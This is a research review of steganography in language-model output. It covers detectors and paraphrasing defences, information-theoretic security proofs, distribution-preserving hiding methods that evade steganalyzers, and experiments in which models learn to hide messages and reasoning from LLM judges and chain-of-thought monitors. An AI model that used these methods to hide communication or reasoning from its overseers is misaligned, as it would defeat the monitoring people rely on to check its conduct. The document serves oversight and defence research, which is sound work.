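Operators can make a filter's flags more likely to be right by checking fewer answers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, 8.3% of its interventions are justified. If one in 100 is, 47.6% are. The paper therefore suggests limiting checks to high-stakes points. For hidden messages, that might mean checking only models with access to confidential documents.

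Another option is to combine the alarms from one account. If an account receives ten answers that all carry token-rank messages, the chance of at least three alarms at the cautious setting is about 94%. For an account with ten clean answers, it is about one in 10,000. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a sender, about half of the accounts with three or more alarms would belong to senders, compared with one alarm in 190 before. However, this assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent. One person's requests often resemble each other, so the real improvement would be smaller. Combining alarms also does nothing against synonym messages, which set off the alarm no more often than clean text.

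### Rewriting with and without the detector

False alarms do less harm if they lead to an automatic rewrite rather than an investigation. StegoGuard-LM gives flagged answers to the small Gemma model, which is told to change the wording and sentence structure but keep the meaning, the facts and any useful detail. It deletes invisible characters. The table shows how many of the 104 messages of each kind became unreadable to the receiver, and how many of the 104 clean answers the system treated the same way.

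| Setting | Token-rank messages broken | Synonym messages broken | Invisible messages broken | Clean answers treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 104 | 103 | 104 | 104 |
| Sensitive detector | 104 | 72 | 104 | 35 |
| Cautious detector | 51 | 1 | 104 | 1 |

The same rewriter broke 103 messages hidden in synonym choices when it rewrote every answer, but only one when it rewrote just the answers flagged by the cautious detector. A better rewriter could hardly do better with that detector, because the other 103 messages would never be flagged for rewriting.

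The cautious setting's failure on token-rank messages may matter more, though, because those messages are much longer. The 53 that got through carried at least 56 bits each, or nearly 3,000 bits in total, compared with at most 412 bits in total for the 103 synonym messages that got through.

Dimgba and Williams counted a message as broken if the receiver could not recover all of it, so parts of a broken message might have survived. There is little sign of this in the token-rank results. After rewriting, the receiver's software still produced 946 bits that could be compared with the original messages, but 49.6% were correct, about the same as random guessing. A sender who repeated the message or added error-correcting bits might do better, but the study did not test that.

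The effect on clean answers is harder to judge. In a later trial with 48 clean answers, the sensitive detector triggered rewrites of 16. The rewrites averaged 0.96 on an automated measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical. But the Gemma model both rewrote the answers and supplied the measure, and no person checked the results. A rewrite can also score high despite changes that a reader would notice. The original answer about time management recommended balancing academic work and personal life. The rewrite of its synonym version left out that recommendation and added one about taking breaks. Such a change does little harm in general advice, but it could be serious in a contract, a prescription or code.

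Making the rewriter less predictable did not help. Dimgba and Williams had it rewrite each answer three times with some randomness in its word choice. Ten of the 312 rewritten synonym messages survived, compared with one of 104 under the fixed version.

### Senders who change their method

A sender who learns that a message has failed can try another method. Dimgba and Williams simulated this with 48 of the answers over four rounds, using the sensitive setting. Half of the senders started with token-rank messages and half with synonyms. After a failure, some kept sending the same thing, some tried variations on the same method, and some switched to the other method.

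Against the fixed rewriter, senders who never changed their approach delivered a total of 10 bits per round. By the last round, those who varied the same method delivered 12 bits, and those who switched methods delivered 19. Every successful delivery used synonyms. Most of the gain came from senders who failed with token-rank messages and then switched to synonyms, which the detector was worse at catching.

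One would expect a sensible sender to behave this way, but the evidence for the size of the effect is weak. The advantage of switching over never changing came from six of the 48 answers, with no difference in the other 42. The result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons in the study (adjusted p = 0.13, where the usual limit is 0.05). The detector had also seen most of these texts during training, and 28 of the 48 answers offered only one usable synonym message, so those senders had nothing to vary.

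The senders were also limited to ready-made messages and could not invent a new method. The two methods that changed the wording were simple, and the study included no distribution-preserving schemes. Its results show how a gap in detection can undermine a good rewriter, but the percentages may be quite different for larger models and more skilful senders.

### Rewriting against other hidden messages

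Earlier experiments also found that rewriting can remove most of a hidden message. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) examines the concern that models might hide steps of their reasoning from the people monitoring them. To show that this was possible, Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to begin its answers with one of 18 stock sentences that looked like harmless introductions. Each sentence stood for the year of an American presidential election. The model used the year to work out a user's politics and then gave the opinion the user would like. It agreed with users about 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered without an intermediate step.

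The researchers then tested paraphrasing as a defence. A sender hid random bits in an answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased it, and a receiver tried to recover the bits. The hiding methods included modified watermarks, coded opening sentences and invented acronyms. In the most effective version of the defence, the paraphraser was also given the question and kept only what was relevant to it. Almost none of the methods got more than two bits per answer through, or about three bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a 40-character message would need more than 100,000 characters of paraphrased text.

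Invented acronyms were the hardest to remove because an acronym unfamiliar to the paraphraser might be a real term that the reader needs. Roger and Greenblatt added a language-model judge that penalised suspicious answers, but a sender who tested answers on the judge first could still get about two bits through on average.

They expected similar trouble wherever a choice affects the content. If a model illustrates an idea with a particular example, a weaker paraphraser may fail to find another that works as well. If the text is a program, the paraphraser may be unable to tell whether two steps can be swapped safely. An operator could require standard examples and a fixed coding style, which would leave the sender fewer choices but would also restrict honest users.

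Paraphrasing did little harm to answers to mathematics questions, but it reduced the score that GPT-4 gave to answers to open-ended requests by 8%. A weak paraphraser loses some quality, but it is also less likely to decode a hidden message and pass it on. The loss of quality may grow as the gap widens between the best models and the ones that people trust to rewrite their output.

Roger and Greenblatt assumed that the sender could not adapt to the paraphraser, since a developer would train the paraphraser after the sending model was finished. Mathew, McCarthy and colleagues (2024), in *Steganography in Large Language Models*, studied models that could adapt, either through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, or through feedback in their prompts. Some of the resulting codes survived both monitoring and paraphrasing. Later work also found that messages carried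 by the content of an answer can survive ordinary rewriting, though Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, removed far more of them by telling the rewriter what to look for.

These findings are compatible with the near-perfect results in StegoGuard-LM, whose synonym messages depended on particular words. A paraphraser that changes the words will usually destroy such messages, but a model trained against a paraphraser can learn to use whatever the paraphraser leaves unchanged. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore suggests that developers who use one paraphraser during training switch to a very different one at release, in the hope that a code adapted to the first will not survive the second.

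## Messages that leave the model's word statistics unchanged

StegoGuard-LM detected token-rank messages because the sender often chose words that a language model would rarely use. Distribution-preserving methods avoid this by choosing each token exactly as often as the model would. Cryptographers have proved that such methods can work, and several research groups have built them. However, the proofs depend on conditions that only some senders can meet, and detectors have found traces of hidden messages in text from software that implements the methods imperfectly.

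### How far stegotext differs from clean text

In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) treated the warden's task as a choice between two explanations for a text, that the sender hid a message in it or that she did not. He had presented an early version of the idea in 1998.

Let P_C(x) be the probability that a particular text x appears as cover text, and P_S(x) the probability that it appears as stegotext. A standard theorem in statistics shows that the warden's best test is to compute log₂(P_C(x)/P_S(x)) and flag the text if the result is below his threshold. A high result means that x is more typical of clean text. Cachin measures the security of a hiding method by the average of this number over clean texts, which is called the relative entropy or divergence:

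D = Σ P_C(x) log₂(P_C(x)/P_S(x)).

D is zero if every text is equally likely to appear as stegotext or as cover text, and positive otherwise. It limits how many stegotexts any warden can catch. A warden who never flags a cover text must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the stegotexts, which is half of them if D is 1 bit, 93% if D is 0.1 bits, and all of them if D is zero.

Accepting a few false alarms does not help him much. If α is his false-positive rate and β is the share of stegotexts he misses, they must satisfy

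α log₂(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/β) ≤ D.

Let D be the relative entropy between the distributions of ordinary texts and stegotexts (texts with hidden messages). If D is 1 bit, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary texts misses at least 47% of stegotexts. If D is zero, the same filter catches exactly 1% of stegotexts, which is no better than flagging texts at random.

Cachin also uses the fact that processing a text cannot increase D. Perplexity, a classifier's score and a language-model judge's rating are all computed from the text, so none of them can contain more evidence than the text itself. If D is zero, a larger or better-trained detector has no advantage over a small one.

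### Two small examples

In the harbour example from the introduction, the model gave "quiet" a probability of 1/2, "empty" 1/4, and "busy" and "foggy" 1/8 each. Suppose the sender writes "quiet" when the next bit of the payload is 0, "empty" when the next bits are 10, "busy" for 110 and "foggy" for 111. If the payload looks like a series of coin tosses, these strings come up with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The sender therefore writes each word exactly as often as the model would, and D is zero. The word carries 1.75 bits on average, which is the full entropy of the model's distribution.

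The match is perfect because every probability here is a half, a quarter or an eighth. Now suppose the model gives "quiet" 0.6 and "empty" 0.4, and the sender hides one bit by choosing between them. Random bits make her write each word half of the time, so

D = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits.

The warden can learn almost nothing from one such choice, but he can learn more from many. In 1,000 similar choices, clean text would contain the likelier word about 600 times and stegotext about 500 times, each with a standard deviation of about 16. A warden who flags every text with fewer than 550 likelier words would wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 clean texts and miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 stegotexts. The table shows how his chances of detecting stegotext improve as he observes more choices.

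| Choices observed | Total divergence (bits) | Stegotexts caught at a false-positive rate of about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 5% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 29 | More than 99.9% |

Cachin uses Stein's lemma to show that, at a fixed false-positive rate, the share of stegotexts that the best test misses eventually shrinks to about 2^(−D) of its previous value with each further choice. The lemma assumes that the choices are independent and that the sender hides bits in all of them or none.

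Hiding a bit where the next word is nearly certain increases D far more. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives the example of a sentence in which "coli" is overwhelmingly likely to come next. If its probability were 0.99 and the sender replaced it with another word half of the time, that one choice would add 0.92 bits to D, more than 30 times as much as the choice between words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. StegoGuard-LM's token-rank messages had this weakness.

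### Wardens with limited computing power

The harbour example requires a payload that looks like coin tosses, but the bits of ordinary messages don't look like that. In standard text encoding, for instance, the eight bits for every English letter begin with 0. The sender can remove such patterns by scrambling her message with a secret key. If the key is truly random, the same length as the message and never reused, the scrambled bits are perfectly random and D stays at zero.

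Most people instead use a short key, which a computer stretches into a long series of numbers that only look random. A warden with unlimited computing power could try every possible key, so D is no longer exactly zero. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) therefore defined security against wardens with limited computing time.

Their definition takes the form of a game. The warden may first collect as many clean texts as he likes. He then sends messages of his own choice to a source that either hides them in its texts or ignores them and returns clean texts of the same length. He has to say which kind of source it is. His advantage is

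|Pr(he answers "stegotext" when the source hides messages) − Pr(he answers "stegotext" when it does not)|.

An advantage of 0 means the warden does no better than guessing, and 1 means he is always right. A method is secure if every warden with a feasible running time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the key length k grows.

Hopper and colleagues proved that secure methods exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. They showed that a warden who could tell stegotext from clean text could also tell truly random numbers from those computed with the secret key, which cryptographers believe nobody can do in a feasible time. In the proof, the warden chooses the hidden messages himself, so knowing or guessing them does not help him.

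Researchers use "provably secure" loosely. Yan and colleagues compared six methods with this label and found that only four leave the model's probabilities unchanged at every step. *SparSamp* (2025), which introduces one of the four, also states that several earlier methods slightly alter the probabilities.

Rounding is a common cause of changes to the model's word statistics. Yan and Murawaki give an example in which a token has a probability of 0.65 and the payload is a 16-bit number. There are 65,536 possible payloads, and 65% of that is 42,598.4. A simple method has to assign a whole number of payloads to the token, so it assigns 42,599, and the token appears 65.0009% of the time. A warden would need billions of such choices to notice the difference. But the method narrows the range of possible payloads as it writes, and rounding matters much more when few are left.

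Making a method for hiding messages more reliable can also distort the model's word probabilities. The receiver's software may split a word into different tokens from the ones the sender used, which can garble the message. Yan and colleagues compare six remedies, three of which change the model's probabilities. Only one of the other three always prevents these errors.

### Which senders the proofs cover

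The proofs for language models assume that the sender controls how the software picks tokens, that the sender and receiver share a secret key, and that the text has enough entropy. They compare the text with output from the same model that contains no hidden message.

Hopper and colleagues state the entropy condition in terms of blocks of text, which can be any fixed length. The most likely next block must always have a probability below one half. "Quiet" fails this test because its probability is exactly one half. A block of two such choices passes, because the most likely combination has a probability of one quarter. If every word were as predictable as the one after "The capital of France is", with a probability of 0.99, a block would need about 70 words to meet the condition. Predictable text can therefore still hide a message, but it has to be much longer.

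The choice of what counts as innocent text causes more trouble. Cachin warned that his definition is only as good as its model of innocent communication. If that model assumed innocent messages were random bits, a perfectly encrypted letter would count as perfectly hidden, but no warden would let prisoners exchange pages of random bits. Similarly, proving that text with a hidden message looks exactly like a language model's output does little for a sender who claims to have written it herself.

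Yan and Murawaki separate the difference between a channel's normal text and the model's output from the difference between the model's output and stegotext. The total difference between normal text and stegotext is at most the sum of the two, and a distribution-preserving method removes only the second. *STEALTH* gives the example of a sender who posts model-written comments under a news article. If most readers write their own comments, the warden can look for signs of AI writing without searching for a hidden message. If most comments come from language models, he learns little from those signs. He learns nothing from them in a chatbot's answers, because everybody expects those to come from a model.

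Someone who runs a model on her own computer can meet all the conditions if AI-written text is unremarkable where she posts it. She can choose a prompt that leaves plenty of entropy in the output and agree on a key with the receiver beforehand.

Customers of a commercial model have less control, because many hiding methods need the probability of every candidate token and companies do not always reveal these probabilities. However, the method in Pang and Bai's *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* only requires the sender to be able to query the model and set its seed. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) also concerns senders who control only the seed and leave the weights, sampling software and output probabilities unchanged. A company that lets customers set the seed may therefore let them hide messages, even if it keeps the probabilities secret.

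An attacker who has taken over a company's server controls the sampler and can share a key with an accomplice. Ordinary users write the prompts, so he can't choose how much entropy the answers have. Someone who reads only the answers may be unable to detect him, but the company can still use replay, as Rinberg and colleagues propose.

The proofs do not cover a model that has learned during training to leak information. The sampler draws its random numbers independently of the model, so the model can send a signal only by changing the probabilities. An investigator who has the original model can look for that change, but Anwar and colleagues point out that hidden reasoning may have no clean reference to compare against.

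People who compose letters by hand, like Simmons's prisoners, are not covered either. Hopper and colleagues assume that a source of innocent text can return to the same point and produce another, independent continuation. A person who has just written one version of a sentence cannot forget it before writing the next, and the researchers warn that a real warden would exploit this. Language models come much closer to meeting the assumption because software can rerun them from any point in a text.

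### Detectors at the level of chance

William Fleshman of the US Army Cyber Institute designed the method in *STEALTH* and tested several detectors on it. He had three open models, Gemma 2 (9 billion weights), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), write comments on news articles. For each model, he compared 2,000 stegotexts with 2,000 comments from an ordinary sampler that contained no hidden message. Another 2,000 comments with no hidden message came from a sampler that worked like his hiding method but used fresh random numbers instead of a payload and key.

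Comparing the two kinds of text without hidden messages showed how much the detectors' results varied by chance. To check whether the detectors could find hidden messages at all, Fleshman added stegotexts from an older method. He deliberately ran that method at 12-bit precision, which is coarse enough to distort the model's probabilities.

Four of the detectors were steganalyzers that were given only the text. Three were small neural networks trained only on the comments, and the fourth was RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. Fleshman never used comments on the same article for both training and testing, so the detectors could not gain an advantage by recognising the subject.

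None of the four detectors could distinguish his stegotexts from honest comments. RoBERTa's AUC was within 0.007 of 0.5, the level of chance, and the others were within 0.015. On the coarse-precision stegotexts, RoBERTa's AUC was 0.585 for Llama and 0.570 for Qwen, but its 0.515 for Gemma was no better than chance. One of the small networks detected the coarse-precision texts from Llama only, and the other two detected none.

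These results depend as much on the detectors as on the hiding method. According to Yan and colleagues, the two small networks that missed every coarse-precision text are among the five detectors that researchers use most often to evaluate hiding methods based on language models. Evading them is therefore weak evidence that a method is secure. However, the networks might have done better with more examples, since Fleshman used only 200 coarse-precision texts per model.

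Fleshman also built a stronger detector that had the sender's own model. For every token, it calculated the probability, the rank among all candidates and the entropy of the choice. It also computed a number that should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if an honest sampler had picked the tokens. He used three standard classifiers to search for patterns in these measurements and in the length of the comment. To help detect his own method, which works in a repeating cycle, he included a check for patterns that recur every few words.

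Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for his stegotexts with every model and classifier, and between 0.48 and 0.54 for the two kinds of honest text. The same detector caught the coarse-precision texts from all three models, with an AUC of up to 0.67. Having the model's probabilities clearly helped, but even 0.67 would be far too low for a filter that judges one comment at a time.

The tests cannot rule out a very slight difference. With 2,000 texts of each kind, chance alone can easily move an AUC by 0.01 or more, so the tests could have missed a true value of 0.51. A detector with that AUC would be useless on a single comment. But if its scores were independent and followed a bell curve, adding them up over 10,000 comments from one sender would raise the AUC to about 0.99. The mathematical proof is therefore the main reason to believe that no such difference exists, and the tests check whether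 the software behaves as the proof requires.

### Tokens that are too rare or too common

A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost every token in its vocabulary, including ones that would make no sense, so an honest sampler very occasionally picks one of these. Software with limited precision may be unable to pick them. At 12 bits, for example, the range from 0 to 1 has only 4,096 steps, and a token with a probability of one in a million may not get a step of its own.

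Cao, Wang and Hu (2026) used this flaw to detect two well-known hiding methods. Their test counts the tokens whose probability under the sender's model is below some threshold, and compares the count with the number expected from ordinary sampling.

In theory, if a hiding method can never write a token that the model might, Cachin's D is infinite, the worst possible value, because the formula divides by zero. In practice, the warden gains much less. He can rule out the method if one of these tokens appears, but he learns very little if none does, because most clean texts don't contain one either. He can only build a case by counting these tokens across a large collection of texts.

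Fleshman ran the test on the comments from all three models together, with about 880,000 tokens for each honest kind and for his own stegotexts. In the table, a positive number means too few very unlikely tokens, and a negative number means too many. The numbers are in standard deviations, so anything beyond about 2 in either direction would rarely occur by chance.

| Kind of text | Probability below 1 in 65,536 | Below 1 in 17 million | Below 1 in 4.3 billion |
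|---|---|---|---|
| Fleshman's stegotexts | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Honest text, his sampler | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Honest text, ordinary sampler | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Older hiding method, 32-bit precision | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Older hiding method, 16-bit precision | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Older hiding method, 12-bit precision | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |

The test easily caught the older method at 12 and 16 bits because the texts contained too many unlikely tokens, whereas Cao, Wang and Hu had been looking for too few. Coarse rounding may have caused some of these tokens to be chosen more often than their probabilities justified. A warden who checked only for missing tokens would have let the 12-bit and 16-bit texts through. At 32 bits, the result for the older method was borderline.

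The ordinary sampler failed the test even though its texts contained no hidden messages. It is the default in Hugging Face's widely used software, and it adds up probabilities in a way that loses some of the smallest ones. At the middle threshold, accurate sampling should have produced about 74 very unlikely tokens in the whole collection, but the score of 6.4 implies only about 19. A warden who treated a shortage as proof of a hidden message would therefore accuse people who had left their software on its default settings. Many services also exclude unlikely tokens to avoid nonsense, so finding none can be normal.

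The warden could instead compare a suspect's texts with honest texts from the same software, which might expose a sender who uses Fleshman's method. His stegotexts contained about 60 tokens below the middle threshold, so the sender would stand out among users of the default sampler for following the model's probabilities too closely. But the comparison would need a lot of text, since the 880,000 tokens came from 6,000 comments. It would also show only that the sender used an unusual sampler, because honest text from Fleshman's sampler has the same surplus of such tokens.

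Tokens with a probability below one in 4.3 billion are too rare for their absence to stand out. Honest sampling should produce fewer than two in the whole collection, so even a sampler that never picked any would score only 1.3. Fleshman calculated that on Qwen2.5, the older method at 32 bits can never produce a group of tokens that a warden would expect to see about once in every 590,000 tokens. For his own method, the figure is about once in 70 quadrillion. He also calculated that rounding errors give a warden an advantage of less than 0.002 even after a million messages.

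### Other traces of a hidden message

Even when a hidden message leaves every word probability unchanged, the point where the text ends can reveal it. Fleshman points out that several earlier methods end a text once the payload is complete, which may not be where the model would have ended it. The sender can avoid this by letting the model continue without a payload until it stops naturally, or by using a method such as Fleshman's, in which the model determines where each comment ends.

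The number of comments can also help a warden detect hidden messages. Fleshman's full proof applies if the sender fixes that number in advance or uses a rule that does not depend on the key. If the sender posts a second comment only when the receiver could not yet read the message, the number depends partly on the key. Fleshman calculates that this could give a warden an advantage of up to about 0.06. In his tests, 37 of 600 messages needed a second comment, and none needed a third. A sender who always posted two comments would avoid the problem but would have to post more text.

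Tiny differences between two computers' calculations can garble a hidden message, which used to give the warden some protection. When Fleshman generated messages on one type of graphics processor and tried to read them on another, two earlier methods failed on every message. His own method recovered every message if the text was long enough, even when the receiver used a model from a different family. An operator therefore cannot assume that hardware differences will stop two parties from communicating.

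One earlier solution to the hardware problem was to run the model at much higher numerical precision than usual. This worked on the computers Fleshman tested, but a warden with both a normal and a high-precision copy of the model can compare the probabilities the two copies give the text and, over many comments, work out which one the sender used. Like the sampler test, this detects unusual software rather than a hidden message, and someone might have an innocent reason for using that software.

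The proofs for language models also cover only the words, not their timing. Hopper and colleagues defined a channel to include the time each bit arrives, and noted that a warden might detect a sender from her timing. In Fleshman's tests, his way of choosing tokens was 3% to 4% slower than ordinary sampling, and checking whether the message was already readable added another 6% to 7%. Readers of a comment section couldn't notice the delay, but a company that timed the answers from its own servers might.

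## Language models as senders and language models as judges

Distribution-preserving methods need control of the software that picks each token. A chatbot that hides a message on its own lacks that control, so it can only choose how to word and format its answer. Several models can already hide messages this way well enough that another language model reading the answer does not detect the message. They are much worse at carrying out a calculation inside innocent-looking text.

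### Hidden messages, open codes and hidden reasoning

Schulz and colleagues compared three behaviours. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it was given inside ordinary-looking text. In encoded reasoning, it works through a problem in a form that people cannot read, without trying to make the text look ordinary. In steganographic reasoning, it works through one problem inside text that seems to be about another.

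Suppose a model has to add 4, 9 and 5 while answering a question about gardening. If the prompt gives the running totals and the model only has to hide them in its answer, it is passing a hidden message. If it writes a string of odd words, each standing for a total, it is reasoning in an open code. Hidden reasoning requires the model to work out each total itself, hide it in the gardening answer and read it back to compute the next.

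This difference matters to people who monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. A model usually has to write down intermediate results to do a long calculation, so if its chain of thought shows no trace of a complicated plan, an overseer can argue that the model has not made one. That argument would fail if the model could hide its reasoning. A model that can only hide messages could secretly pass on a conclusion, but it would still have to reach that conclusion in plain view or within the few steps it can manage without writing.

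Schulz and colleagues turned off the chain of thought and studied the answers, because models have limited control over their chains of thought and this could have been mistaken for a lack of skill. Each answer had to respond to an ordinary request and also record the steps of a second task. In one such task, the model kept a running total, reduced to its remainder after division by 2 or 3. In another, a shell game, it tracked a ball under five moving cups.

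A model can compute such totals internally, so a correct total does not prove that it used the text to do the calculation. The shell game is a better test because, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a model of fixed size can track the ball without writing anything down for only a limited number of moves.

### What the judge noticed

Most of the hiding methods changed only the formatting of an answer, such as its spacing, capitals or bold type. The judge, GPT-5-mini, received the request and the answer but not the hiding method. It rated how suspicious each answer was from 1 to 10, and answers rated 3 or less counted as covert.

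To find out what these scores meant, the researchers had a program insert random values into several hundred existing answers. They also tested clean answers and answers that began with conspicuous digits or unrelated words. They used three versions of the judge's prompt in different parts of the study. The table shows the share of texts that scored above 3, and a dash means they did not test that combination.

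| Text | Full answers to reasoning questions | Openings of chat answers | Full chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers from the datasets | 6% | 5% | 1% |
| Altered capitals | 6% | – | – |
| Altered spacing | 6% | 7% | 3% |
| Altered line breaks | – | 1% | 0% |
| Whole sentences in bold, italics or code type | – | 1% | 7% |
| Single words in bold, italics or code type | 9% | 24% | 36% |
| Added interjections | – | 67% | 80% |
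| Digits at the start | 96% | – | 98% |
| Unrelated words at the start | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The language-model judge reliably caught material that was clearly out of place, but it flagged altered capitals exactly as often as clean text, and altered spacing only slightly more often. The judge had instructions to ignore typos and messy reasoning, which may partly explain this. A language-model judge is a poor substitute for simple character checks, since a short script would find double spaces immediately.

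Schulz and colleagues point out that a judge with a description of the scheme could decode the formatting directly. Each scheme is a fixed rule with no secret key, so anyone who knows the rule can read the values. Scrambling the values first would not hide everything, since an informed judge would still see irregular spacing where a clean answer has only single spaces. These schemes are insecure by the usual standard in steganography, which assumes that the warden knows the method. A low score from GPT-5-mini means only that the text looks ordinary to a capable reader who does not know what to look for.

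Even a hint in the prompt may help a judge detect hidden messages. Only the prompt for full chat answers mentioned hidden information, and with it the judge flagged 36% of the answers that had single words in bold, italics or code type. With the other two prompts, it flagged 9% and 24%, but those prompts covered different texts, so the hint may not explain the whole gap.

### Messages that got through

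In the first experiment, eight models received instructions and two worked examples but no special training. They had to record ten values in the opening of an answer to a real chatbot user's question. With whole-sentence formatting, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 87% of the values right and had an average suspicion score of 1.2. Guessing among the five possible values would have got 20% right. Several other combinations of model and scheme were also accurate and covert. Claude models did not take part because they often refused.

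Each of these messages consisted of ten choices among five values, so it could carry at most 23 bits, less than three characters of plain text. A longer answer could carry more, but it would also contain more altered formatting for a script to find.

Reinforcement learning made a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, almost perfect at hiding messages with a given scheme within about 100 training steps. When the model could design its own scheme, it reached 99% accuracy within 140 steps. Training also penalized the model for arousing the judge's suspicion, and its average suspicion score with the given scheme fell from 2.6 to 1.1.

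GPT-5-mini provided both the penalty during training and the final scores. The model may therefore have learned what GPT-5-mini fails to detect, and a different judge might have detected more. Training did not always produce a subtle method. One early run settled on a header of bold and plain words at the top of the answer, and the judge flagged 85% of answers with such a header in a test.

### Why hidden reasoning stalled

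The same eight models did far worse when they had to compute the values themselves. They usually recorded the first few correctly and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first steps internally and then wrote down the results, which is a form of messaging. On the shell game, no model gave more correct final answers with hidden reasoning than when it answered immediately, although GPT-5.5 did improve when it could use an open code.

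With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to reason in an open code almost immediately, but its accuracy at hidden reasoning was only 69% after 760 steps, where chance was 50%. The task had five values. The model always got the first one right and was close to chance from the third onward. Getting two values right and guessing the other three would give 70%, so the 69% figure overstates the model's ability at hidden reasoning.

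The model's suspicion score fell to 1.0, the lowest possible, so it had learned to avoid suspicion but not to calculate. The penalty for suspicion cannot explain this failure, because the same model learned to hide messages under the same penalty. Letting the model design its own scheme did not help, and its accuracy stayed between 54% and 59%.

The researchers also trained six models by supervised fine-tuning, using finished answers that already contained the correct hidden values, so the models did not have to discover the behaviour by trial and error. In six of the eleven combinations of model and task, the model learned hidden reasoning, but it needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as for messaging. In the other five, it had not learned hidden reasoning when the researchers stopped training, in most cases after about ten times as many steps as messaging had taken.

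The ability can also appear suddenly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 500 training steps to learn messaging on one task and 10,200 to learn hidden reasoning. During the hidden-reasoning training, it never got all nine values in an answer right until step 4,300, and at about step 9,500 it still did so less than 10% of the time. About 900 steps later, it did so more than 90% of the time. A developer who tested only for complete, correct sequences at step 9,000 could easily have concluded that the model was far from learning the skill.

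Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from how much the model has to do in one forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces one token. For hidden reasoning, it must read back the last value, compute the next, hide it and continue an unrelated text, all in that one pass. Their experiments did not test this explanation directly. *NEST* (2026), a study of 34 models, also describes the difficulty of reasoning in secret while writing unrelated text. It found that the best current models could manage only the simplest hidden reasoning, in toy counting tasks.

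### A task full of arbitrary choices

The main exception was a packing problem. The model had to try many combinations of items, add up the value and weight of each, and report the best one that stayed under a weight limit. The combinations were supposed to be arbitrary, so the model could record the hidden values in its choices without making the answer worse.

GPT-5.5 succeeded here from instructions and examples alone. It tracked a value through 24 changes and gave the correct final answer 92% of the time. When it had to answer immediately, it was right 46% of the time, which is about chance. None of the other eight models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5, tracked the value through all 24 changes. The best of them, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, fell to chance about halfway through.

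After about 20 steps of reinforcement learning, even Qwen3.6-35B-A3B recorded every value correctly. The training rewarded the model for each hidden value, which no developer would do by accident.

A more realistic version rewarded only the final answer and deducted points for suspicion. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned nothing in 40 steps. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B always answered correctly by step 30, and it had started to record all the intermediate values even though nothing rewarded this. The prompt described the code, so the model did not invent it.

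To check whether the two successful models were using their notes, the researchers changed one recorded value and let each model continue. After the change, 84% of one model's later values and 71% of the other's were consistent with the changed value. If the models had been computing the values internally without using the notes, they would have returned to the correct ones.

When the larger model learned from the final answer alone, the judge gave it an average suspicion score of 5.2. The score was still about 4 when training stopped, above the limit for covert text, though more training might have lowered it further. It is uncertain how reliable these scores are, since the researchers did not check the judge on packing answers as they had on other texts.

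Schulz and colleagues think the packing task was easy because the model had nothing else to do at the points where it hid a value. Programming agents face many similar choices, for example when they name variables, so they recommend that monitors pay particular attention to these choices. An operator could also remove some of them, for instance by having ordinary software generate the combinations to try.

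### An earlier sign of hidden reasoning

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025) reported that leading models could pass hidden messages. It also tested whether GPT-4.5 could follow a series of moves while hiding its working in an unrelated answer. The model's accuracy rose slightly, from 72.1% without hidden working to about 75.6% with a scheme based on sentence initials and 75.5% with one based on word counts.

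Schulz and colleagues tried to reproduce this with seven models of similar ability from the same period, because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. They noticed that the instructions for hiding the working explained the task a second time, which the comparison prompt did not. When they added that explanation to the comparison prompt, without asking for any hiding, six of the seven models improved by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points, and the advantage of word counts disappeared.

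Two models still did better with sentence initials, by 3.7 and 5.3 points in a larger test, but they weren't using the code. Their initials matched the correct steps no more often than chance, and one model wrote about four and a half sentences with suitable initials on average, whether it had three moves to record or twelve. The researchers suspect that trying to follow the scheme made the models work through the moves one at a time, though they have not tested this. An improvement in a model's answers is therefore only weak evidence of hidden reasoning on its own.

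### Scoring the sender and receiver separately

Most studies count a hidden message as a success if the receiver recovers it, so a failure doesn't show whether the sender or the receiver made the mistake. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined the two separately in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash to hide short phrases in 7,200 answers, using six kinds of code. The model that hid each phrase then tried to recover it. Independently, a program that was given the phrase searched the answer for it.

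The receivers recovered 4,821 phrases and missed 168 that the program could find. The program could not find 946 of the recovered phrases, about one in five, either in plain sight or in any pattern it could check. A real warden would do worse because he would not know what phrase to search for.

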